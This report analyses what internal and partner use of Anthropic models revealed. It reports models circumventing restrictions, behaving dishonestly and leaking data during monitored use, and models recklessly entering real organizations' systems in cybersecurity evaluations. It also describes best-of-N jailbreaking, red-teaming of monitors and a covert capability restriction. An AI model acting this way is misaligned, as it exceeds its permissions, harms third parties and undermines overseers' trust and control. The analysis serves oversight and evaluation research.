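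Anthropic's reported rates show roughly how much use it takes to find the rarer failures. They are shares of completions, or single outputs of the model, so a long task contains many. The monitoring software found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (1 in 10,000) and clearly dishonest behavior in less than 0.0002% (2 in a million). It also found unauthorized data transfers, such as sharing confidential material with a colleague through a publicly accessible web page, in less than 0.0002%.

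The next table is calculated as if these limits were the actual rates and each person's use produced 500 independent completions a day. The numbers of people and completions are illustrative.

| Who uses the model | Completions | Chance of at least one case at 1 in 10,000 | At 2 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 testers for one day | 15,000 | 78% | 3% |
| 30 testers for six weeks | 630,000 | over 99.9% | 72% |
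| 3,000 employees for one day | 1.5 million | over 99.9% | 95% |

A small group would probably encounter the more common failure within a day, though someone would still have to recognize it. The group would almost certainly miss the rarer failure, but a whole company would probably produce a case of it on the first day.

Under the rule of three, a developer would need 1.5 million independent completions without a case to set an upper limit of 2 in a million (3 / 0.000002 = 1,500,000), the same number as in the last row. The real number would have to be higher, because completions within one task resemble each other. If a task contains 100 completions and ρ, the measure of their similarity, is 0.1, the formula for the effective sample size divides the number of completions by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so a developer would need about 16 million.

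Anthropic saw no clear case of the dishonest behavior in the final version, but this is weak evidence that it improved on the earlier versions. If the earlier rate was at most 2 in a million, a final version with the same rate would have had at least a 37% chance of producing half a million completions without a case. More common failures are better evidence of progress because changes in them are easier to measure. The monitoring software still found attempts to get around restrictions in the final version, but to a lesser extent.

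All these rates come from one company's monitored use. Anthropic warns that attempts to hide a forbidden action could be more frequent where the opportunity is more obvious.

### A pilot without serious incidents

While employees were using the model, some outside partners tried it in a small pilot. They reported no serious alignment incidents and raised no concerns that employees hadn't. Some of these partners had used the earlier versions that caused trouble inside Anthropic, so later improvements to the model can't fully explain why they reported no serious incidents.

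The pilot may have been too small to reveal rare failures. If the partners' use amounted to, for illustration, 10,000 independent completions, a failure that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have had a 37% chance of never appearing, and one that occurs at a rate of 2 in a million would have had a 98% chance.

The partners may also have given the model fewer permissions. An organization trying an unfamiliar model on a limited project has little reason to give it access to the organization's most important systems, whereas Anthropic's employees let it work on their own code and computing clusters. But tight permissions don't necessarily prevent this kind of failure. Anthropic saw attempts to get around restrictions most often when the model lacked the access it needed for a task, or when an outage or a bug got in the way. The model might therefore make more attempts than usual in a tightly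 restricted pilot, though they would do less damage.

Monitoring is perhaps the most important difference between internal use and the pilot. Inside the company, software checked most of what the model did as an agent, while the good news from the pilot was a lack of reports. Anthropic often learns about strange behavior outside the company from thumbs-down ratings, emails and social media posts, which all depend on someone noticing the behavior and choosing to report it.

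Anthropic has not published enough to distinguish between these explanations. It could do so by running the same monitoring software on the partners' transcripts, with their consent, and comparing the rates per completion. The company did not treat the pilot as reassuring, and it urged the organizations in Project Glasswing, the restricted release that followed, not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

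### An incident that went unread for seven months

Anthropic's monitoring of daily use did not cover training runs or most evaluations. The company logged all training runs and most evaluations so that it could investigate them later.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic later said it had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have reached the internet.

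In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. After a preliminary look, the company does not consider it more severe than the other three.

The January incident happened more than three weeks before employees started using Mythos Preview. The runs in the four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so Anthropic already had a record of a very long session in which a model did real harm while pursuing its assigned task. The 24-hour check had too few sessions like that. Someone who had read the transcript in January might well have designed the check differently. However, the earlier model had been told to attack a target, while Anthropic's employees were mostly asking for ordinary work.

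Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The search was impressively large, but it rules out other incidents only to the extent that it would have recognized them. It found all four known incidents, but four is too few to show that it is reliable. A method that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). The incidents Anthropic already knew about may also have been easier to recognize than others.

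Dividing the incidents by the number of transcripts would be even less informative, because most transcripts in the large search had nothing to do with hacking exercises. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million of the transcripts in that search. The first search concentrated on exercises that might have had internet access, and it found six runs in 141,000, or about 1 in 23,500.

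Anthropic also changed its opinion of the transcripts after reading them more carefully. In July it had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. Anthropic had seen milder recklessness in Mythos Preview that spring.

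Anthropic's audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, but Anthropic has since added one. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to more transcripts and to employees. Anthropic had found the fourth incident while preparing for this investigation, so arranging the review was useful even before METR reached any conclusions.

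### What outsiders can learn about internal use

The public knows about Mythos Preview's incidents because Anthropic described them in a system card, the first it had published for a model it was not making generally available. Outsiders are legally entitled to much less information than the card provided.

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. They must send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates almost the same duty, but the summaries will go to a new office in the state's financial regulator, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

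California law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people or to at least $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Canceled evaluations and a leaked piece of code fall far below that threshold. Such incidents may still be evidence of a larger risk, but the developer is the first to judge whether they are, and the state sees only the developer's summary.

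Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. New York allows 72 hours, and the report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. These deadlines help little when a developer takes seven months to find an incident. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly anonymized, aggregated report on the incidents it has reviewed, so readers may not learn which company or model was involved.

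Regulators will also find it hard to check what they receive. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the summaries are confidential and need not include the underlying evaluation data, and that neither law provides for independent verification. Both laws refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company without defining the word. They also don't specify which changes to a model require a new disclosure between regular reports, which is a significant gap for a model like Mythos Preview, whose versions differed noticeably over a few weeks.

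SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), but someone has to discover that a statement is false. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Employees are the most likely to know what happened during internal use, and Kwon and Casper note that California's law protects some employees who speak out, while New York's has no such protection.

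Voluntary answers can be even less informative. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked developers how much safety testing they required before broad internal use. OpenAI referred to its public safety framework, which calls for additional safeguards during development once a model reaches, or is likely to reach, the highest level of capability. It said it had no such model. That may have been accurate, but the answer didn't explain how OpenAI tested the models its employees were using.

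Delaney and colleagues propose a fuller report that would satisfy both state laws and the European Union's code of practice. A developer would have to argue that its internal use of a model is safe, present the strongest counterarguments and list any worrying behavior that employees or monitors had seen. The threshold for listing an incident would be deliberately low, so that regulators could see warning signs before anyone had confirmed a serious problem. If a more capable model or an unexpected incident significantly undermined the previous safety argument, the developer would have 14 days to submit a new one. If those 14 days ran from the start of internal use, Anthropic would have had to submit a report on Mythos Preview by about 10 March, four weeks before it published the system card.

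A report due that early would have contained less, since many of the incidents may not have happened yet. The updates would be the useful part, because they would show a regulator how the developer's view changed as employees used the model.

Charnock and colleagues give a more specific list of what a developer should disclose. It includes the number of employees with access, the tasks they give a model, how long the model works without human direction, how the developer has tested its safeguards, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Because such details could help competitors or people trying to evade the safeguards, they propose publishing general summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. Anthropic has already done something similar. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's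 monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

Their example disclosures also include the share of internal computing that goes to such models, but not the number of completions or tasks that the developer monitored. That number would be easy to add and would reveal little about a company's methods. Without it, a regulator who learns that monitoring found no dishonest behavior can't tell whether the developer has ruled out a rate of 1 in a thousand or 1 in a million.

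## Claude Code in March and April 2026: staff used a different version from customers

Between 4 March and 20 April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that worsened Claude Code, its coding agent. Employees missed the problems, even though they were finding faults in Mythos Preview at the time. Customers complained for weeks before the company could explain what had gone wrong.

Few products should benefit more from dogfooding than Claude Code. Many Anthropic employees are programmers, so they resemble the tool's customers far more closely than Google's staff resembled the users of Buzz. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that Anthropic gives new features to all its employees and some early customers before the public. It releases a feature only if enough employees use it and keep using it. But the public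 is much larger than this group of testers. One Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people.

### Three changes in seven weeks

Most of what outsiders know about the changes comes from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April.

Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and an effort setting controls how much it reasons. More reasoning usually gives better results but takes longer. Some customers found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, launched in February, reasoned for so long at high effort that Claude Code seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent, so on 4 March the company made medium the default and told users in a dialog box. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made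 the setting easier to see, but most people left it on medium, and on 7 April the company changed the default back to high.

On 26 March, in the next change, Anthropic began deleting Claude's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, to make them cheaper and faster to resume. This reasoning normally stays in the conversation and gives the model a record of why it made each edit. The deletion should have happened once per session, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, leaving only the latest block of reasoning. As Claude lost more of this record, customers saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tool. The bug also made each request use up more of a customer's allowance, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

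On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. To shorten its output, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the word limits on 20 April.

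None of this affected customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API. The faults were in the software around the model, so a developer that tested only the model would have found nothing wrong.

### Why employees missed the problems

Many employees were using a version of Claude Code built for testing new features, although Anthropic did not say how many. This difference mattered most for the bug that deleted reasoning. An unrelated, internal-only experiment with message queuing made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had.

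The bug also got past several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. A test that opens a new session, does a job and closes it would never trigger the bug, because the session has to sit idle for an hour first. Employees presumably leave sessions idle that long too, so the idle hour alone doesn't explain why they didn't see the bug, and the two experiments probably explain more.

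The version difference is a poor explanation for the lower effort setting. Anthropic's tests had detected the loss of intelligence, but the company misjudged how much customers would mind. Employees who work on Claude Code also know that the setting exists and can change it. One customer wrote on the forum Hacker News that he learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day of work as a result.

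The word limit had gone through several weeks of internal testing, but its effect may have been too small for anyone to notice. If the 3% drop means three more failures per 100 tasks, a programmer who gives Claude 30 tasks will see about one extra failure and have no reason to blame the system prompt.

Even a dedicated outside test would have struggled to detect the effect of the word limit. The independent tracker Marginlab runs the public version of Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, one day's results can reveal only changes of about 14 percentage points or more, and detecting a change of 2.3 points takes 1,400 tasks. The word limit lasted four days, so Marginlab could have run about 200 tasks, enough to detect a change of roughly 7 points.

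Employees had also been using auto mode, in which another model approves or blocks Claude's actions, since January, while the public first got it on 24 March. People who use it probably watch fewer of the steps. The lower effort setting and the deleted reasoning affected only Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and from 24 February employees could use a newer model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic does not list this access among its reasons, but employees who had switched to Mythos Preview for their hardest work would have been less likely to notice that the older models had become worse.

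### What customers supplied

Anthropic said users made the diagnosis possible by sending reports through the product's feedback command and posting specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

A Hacker News discussion in early April shows why such reports are useful. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts there as bcherny, at first attributed the complaints mainly to known changes in settings. He then asked dissatisfied users for the IDs of their feedback reports, which let his team read the conversations. One user posted five. Cherny found that every request in those sessions had used high effort, so the lower default could not be the cause. Claude had written no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

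Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how long to reason, and suggested switching it off. The user did so and reported similarly poor results. Anthropic didn't mention adaptive thinking in its 23 April explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether the company ruled it out or still had a fourth problem to fix. Still, Cherny got a specific lead from five transcripts, which he could not have got from a much larger number of complaints that Claude had become "dumber".

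The most detailed evidence from customers was an analysis of 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April, posted online as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) identifies benvanik as Ben Vanik and reports that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, had submitted the findings to Anthropic as a public complaint. TechRadar quotes her as writing that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences. The complaint dates from 2 April and drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*.

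Vanik measured what Claude did as well as how its output felt. Claude read 6.6 files for every edit up to 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of its edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and he interrupted it more than six times as often per action.

Anthropic's account supports part of this. The company confirmed that it had reduced the default effort in March, and less reasoning could plausibly lead to hastier edits. It also confirmed the bug that deleted reasoning, but Vanik's data cover only its first week and end before the word limit began.

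His data also show a decline that Anthropic's three changes can't explain. Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change. Cherny acknowledged that adaptive thinking, which became the default on 9 February, would have affected reasoning depth. Opus 4.6 was also new that month, so Vanik's best sessions probably included some with an older model.

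Vanik attributed the decline mainly to an update that hid Claude's reasoning from users, because the two coincided in early March. Anthropic rejected this explanation, and Cherny replied that the update changed only the display. A file without visible reasoning would look the same whether or not Claude had reasoned, so Claude, which Vanik had used to write the analysis, could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. Vanik also suspected that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. His evidence for this was mixed, because he estimated that in March Claude reasoned less outside working hours than during them. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models.

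Some of the extra interruptions may also have come from the difficulty of supervising more sessions. In March, Vanik went from running at most three sessions at once to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. He described this expansion but blamed the interruptions on the model's errors. His table also lists 5,608 prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model. Each prompt needs at least one request, so some of February's records must be missing, and the 80-fold rise in requests that he reports for March is unreliable. But the fall in files read per edit began before he expanded his work, so the expansion can't account for all of it.

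### Many complaints and a slow diagnosis

Anthropic had a similar problem the previous summer. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in the systems that run the company's models. In one, which began on 5 August 2025, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but after a routine change on 29 August the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their next messages usually went to the same server, so some customers had a very poor session while others noticed nothing.

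In late August, a configuration error began occasionally putting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Around the same time, new code exposed a bug in the software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips. The bug sometimes made a model skip the most likely next word.

In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the early reports from normal variation in user feedback. It had reason to be skeptical, because people often believe a chatbot is getting worse. In late 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 dumber, and OpenAI denied having changed it significantly, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

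Having more users does not solve this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a product has a million users and 2% of them complain in an ordinary week. That total of 20,000 complaints goes up or down by 2,000 for reasons such as press coverage. If a new fault affects 100,000 people and raises their complaint rate from 2% to 2.5%, it adds 500 complaints, far too few to stand out. With ten million users and the same percentages, the fault would add 5,000 complaints, but the ordinary variation would also grow tenfold, to 20,000.

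Problems with a distinctive symptom are much easier to trace. Anthropic reversed the error behind the stray Thai characters after eight days, but took 30 days to correct the routing fault, which affected users could describe only as bad answers. Most of the 2026 problems had similarly vague symptoms. They also overlapped, so after Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, customers' sessions that had been idle kept losing Claude's reasoning for another three days.

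Privacy rules slow diagnosis further, because Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. Customers may well prefer this restriction, but when someone posts a complaint without a transcript, engineers learn that something is wrong and little about where to look.

Outside measurements were also inconsistent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. She also cites tests by another security company, Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. The much older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, so the tests show almost no sign of a decline.

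Customers had met the problems, noticed them and reported them, and the delay came in acting on their reports. Nolan writes that Anthropic at first implied that users were largely to blame. Engineers had been investigating since early March, but neither employees' use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems at first. A company that trusts its internal testing can easily take a failure to reproduce a problem as a reason to doubt the customers who reported it.

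### The remedies

Anthropic promised that a larger share of its staff would use exactly the same version as customers. This should help with faults that are hidden only in the employees' version, but the change to the display had hidden the deleted reasoning in the public version too. Moving employees to the public version also means fewer of them test the next one, so Anthropic needs some people on each version and needs to know which group a report comes from.

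Anthropic also promised longer trials, or "soak periods", for changes that might make Claude less intelligent. A longer trial would have made it more likely that somebody triggered the bug in idle sessions, but it might not have helped with the word limit, which had already passed several weeks of testing. The broader evaluations that Anthropic now plans to run for every change to the system prompt are the better remedy for that problem, because one of them did detect the drop.

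Gradual rollout is probably the most useful of the promised changes, provided that Anthropic chooses the first recipients at random and compares them with everyone else. Suppose the 100,000 people with the fault in the earlier example are a random tenth of all users, chosen to get a new version first. About 2,000 of them would complain in an ordinary week without the fault, and 2,500 would complain with it, a difference far too large to be chance. Press coverage would affect both groups alike, so Anthropic could attribute the 500 extra complaints, which were too few to notice in the total for all users, to the new version.

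Anthropic had also made promises after the 2025 faults, when it said it had developed more sensitive evaluations and would run them continuously on the systems customers use. About six months later, when it began investigating the Claude Code complaints, its evaluations initially failed to reproduce the problems. The 2026 problems were in a different layer of software, so the earlier remedies may have worked against the faults they were meant for, but they did not give Anthropic a general method for detecting a decline.

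Some customers doubted that the April fixes were complete. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports a Reddit user's claim that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic withdrew the word limit. The user wrote a script to counteract these instructions and found that the output improved. InfoQ took this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's opinion of his own fix is weak evidence, and the remaining instructions may have differed from the withdrawn word limit.

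In July, the Claude Code team described several of its practices to Willison. One person must approve every change to the system prompt, and each model has its own version of the prompt. When a code change causes an incident, the team adds that change to the tests for its automated reviewer. It also turns common complaints into evaluations, for example of Claude stopping partway through a job to ask whether it should continue. Vanik had written a script to catch this behavior, and it did so 40 times in under three weeks in March.

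These practices address the right weaknesses, though some may predate April. Anthropic has not reported how many employees now use the public version, or whether it finds faults sooner than before. Thariq Shihipar, another member of the team, told Willison that employees were using Claude Code on a rewritten version of Bun, the software it runs on. Willison later found that customers had apparently had the rewritten version since 17 June. Wu said "We don't have complete confidence" when Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a change to the system prompt had improved the product.

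## Project Glasswing and Claude Fable 5: from fifty partner organizations to the public

Starting in April 2026, Anthropic gave its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 50 organizations, which used it to look for security flaws in software. On 9 June it released a closely related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. By the evening of 12 June, AI researchers had forced Anthropic to abandon a hidden restriction on Fable 5. The US government had also learned that Amazon researchers could get past some of the model's safeguards, and Anthropic had taken Fable 5 offline on government orders.

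Anthropic could hardly have foreseen any of this from the partner organizations' two months of use. The partners had been using a model without the new safeguards, for one kind of work, and wanted it to succeed.

### Fifty partners and ten thousand flaws

Anthropic named the program Project Glasswing. Its launch partners, listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could use them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so participants had little reason to limit their use because of cost.

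By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

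These results mostly measure how useful the model was. A list of 10,000 flaws doesn't show how many others the model missed. A partner could estimate that by planting 100 known flaws in a copy of its code and counting how many the model finds. The partners' published results also include very little about false alarms. Cloudflare's team thought the model raised fewer than human testers do, but Anthropic did not give a figure.

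Anthropic learned more about false alarms from a separate project, in which it used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source programs. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. About 9% were false alarms, and another 28% were real but overrated. These rates are useful for deciding which flaws to fix first, and Anthropic could measure them only because experts checked the reports one by one. The percentages may not apply to the partners' 10,000, because partners may have discarded false alarms before counting.

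The scan revealed that the volunteers who maintain open-source software could not keep up with the reports of flaws, a problem that a test of the model's abilities would probably have missed. Of an estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, only 75 had patches by late May, partly because many reports were recent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A survey of the model's users would not have included these maintainers, because they weren't using it.

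Anthropic's May results do not include a count of reckless actions like those it had recorded in its own offices, and readers cannot infer from the number of flaws found whether any such actions occurred at the partner organizations.

### What partners can report

On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organizations would join, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. The expansion brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), which also reported that Anthropic declined to name the new organizations.

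A developer learns much more from new organizations than from extra staff at the old ones. Suppose each of the first 50 partners had 100 people using the model, and that ρ, the measure of how alike colleagues' experiences are, was 0.05. The formula for effective sample size reduces these 5,000 people to about 840 independent ones. The total could grow to 20,000 people in two ways. Quadrupling the number of users at each partner would raise the effective sample only to about 950, while adding 150 similar organizations would raise it to about 3,400. All of these inputs are illustrative.

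Security engineers might notice that the model misjudges severity, but even 3,400 independent ones have no reason to ask it for advice on a divorce or help with a chemistry degree. Anthropic also picked organizations it trusted not to misuse the model, so it could not expect them to show how a criminal would use it.

Partners also have good reasons to keep quiet, because describing a flaw before most people have installed the fix helps attackers. The software industry therefore usually waits 90 days after a discovery, or about 45 days after a patch, before publishing details. Anthropic followed this convention and published totals and a few examples. This protects the public, but outsiders can't check most of the results. Confidentiality can also make it harder for the developer to learn from mistakes. An engineer at a bank who wants to report a bad answer may first have to remove the bank's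 code from the transcript, and the model's mistake may make no sense without that code.

Enterprise customers with early access also piloted Fable 5 before its release. They ran their own tests, and Anthropic published some of the results in its launch announcement. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 took one day to make a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase that would have taken a whole team over two months by hand. The trading firm IMC reported that the model did very well on nearly all of the firm's trading analysis tests, which covered looking up facts, reasoning about concepts, finding root causes and calculating expected values.

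This pilot covered more kinds of work than Glasswing did, but it also measured speed and accuracy on tasks customers wanted done. Stripe's two months appear to be an estimate, not the time a real team took to do the same job. The announcement also doesn't give the number of errors Stripe's engineers had to correct afterwards, which would have been more useful to Anthropic than the time saved.

### The price of keeping records

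A developer that can read records of how customers use a model depends less on what they choose to report. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring every customer to accept 30-day retention of prompts and outputs. The rule covered all "Mythos-class" models, those about as capable as Mythos Preview, even when customers used them through another company's cloud service. It did not take effect until 9 June, after Glasswing's first two months.

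Consumers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. But many businesses had negotiated zero data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned them that the new rule overrode those agreements and that they could not opt out.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the retained data, and that only a small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation, for example after software flags it.

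A single flag is weak evidence of an attack. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. If the rate were exactly 5% for every customer, an innocent customer would have about a 40% chance of setting off a filter at least once in ten sessions. Three hundred flags from one account in an hour would be far more suspicious. Anthropic could detect that pattern by keeping a running count of each account's flags, without storing the text of the sessions. But it needs the text to find out what the attacker tried, whether any attempt succeeded, and whether other accounts were part of the same campaign.

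Microsoft offered Fable 5 to its customers but kept it from its own employees while it studied Anthropic's data retention terms, according to Techzine's *Microsoft is exploring the use of Claude Fable*. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* traces the story to reports by Reuters and The Verge on 10 June. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* adds that the terms conflicted with Microsoft's zero-retention standard. Microsoft was a launch partner in Glasswing and employs many programmers, so Anthropic lost a large group of skilled users who could have reported faults.

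Suppose 300 of a developer's 1,000 business customers insist on zero retention. If the developer agrees, it gets records from the other 700 and occasional complaints from the 300. If it refuses and all 300 leave, it loses their complaints and gains no records. A developer therefore learns more from mandatory retention only if enough reluctant customers stay. The requirement may still prevent some misuse, since an attacker who steals a trusted bank's password can no longer work unrecorded. Anthropic says it has seen thefts of this kind.

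Both leading developers soon looked for a compromise. In August, OpenAI announced a system for monitoring its frontier models without retaining customers' prompts and outputs, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). Anthropic followed on 1 September, the day it launched Fable 5.1 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design the company worked out with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still looks for patterns across sessions and accounts, but sends any warning to the customer.

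Regulated companies had asked for this, and their staff may well be better than Anthropic at judging the warnings. A bank's reviewer knows whether a colleague was supposed to be testing the bank's defenses that day. But nobody at Anthropic reads the flagged material, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. If the reviewer finds a new jailbreak, disciplines the employee and closes the case, Anthropic may never hear of it. Anthropic may also never hear of harmless requests that the filters wrongly flagged, which it had hoped to study with the retained data.

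Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day retention as the default as of November 2026, including for Fable 5.2. Eligible organizations can temporarily use zero retention while Anthropic introduces the new system, so Willing's description of the change as Anthropic backing away from its requirement is true only for those customers.

### What Glasswing could not test

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic launched them on the same day, with Mythos 5 going to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 has filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. When a filter flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity filters because most of the partners' requests would trigger them.

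Glasswing therefore did not test whether the public version's safeguards worked. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release, and it released Fable 5 a week later. In the weeks before launch, outsiders including the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testing firms had been attacking the safeguards. Together with Anthropic's own teams, they spent thousands of hours on this testing.

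None of them found a universal jailbreak, though the UK institute made progress toward one in a short initial test. One part of this effort, a bug bounty, lasted over 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent hours without a success put the success rate below about one per 330 hours. The public can repeat that amount of work very quickly. If 1 in 100,000 of 100 million users spends an hour attacking the model, that adds another 1,000 hours, from different people with different ideas.

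### Three days in public

The first serious objection, however, came from people reading the 319-page system card. Willison, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with highlighting a passage about requests that concern frontier AI development, such as the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective without telling the user. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the company wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break that rule.

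AI researchers were furious, including some who usually side with Anthropic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models so underhandedly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else who tried to do the same.

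Users would have had great difficulty discovering the restriction. Anthropic estimated that it affected 0.03% of traffic, and most of those requests would have come from a small number of AI developers. A developer who got a poor answer would have had no way to know whether Anthropic had weakened it or the model had made a mistake. That spring, Claude Code's customers had needed weeks to get an explanation for a much broader decline, which Anthropic had not intended.

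Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, a day after the launch, and apologized. Users would now see when a flagged request was sent to Opus 4.8, as they did for cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for having hidden the safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company could target an invisible one more narrowly and launch sooner, with few false alarms.

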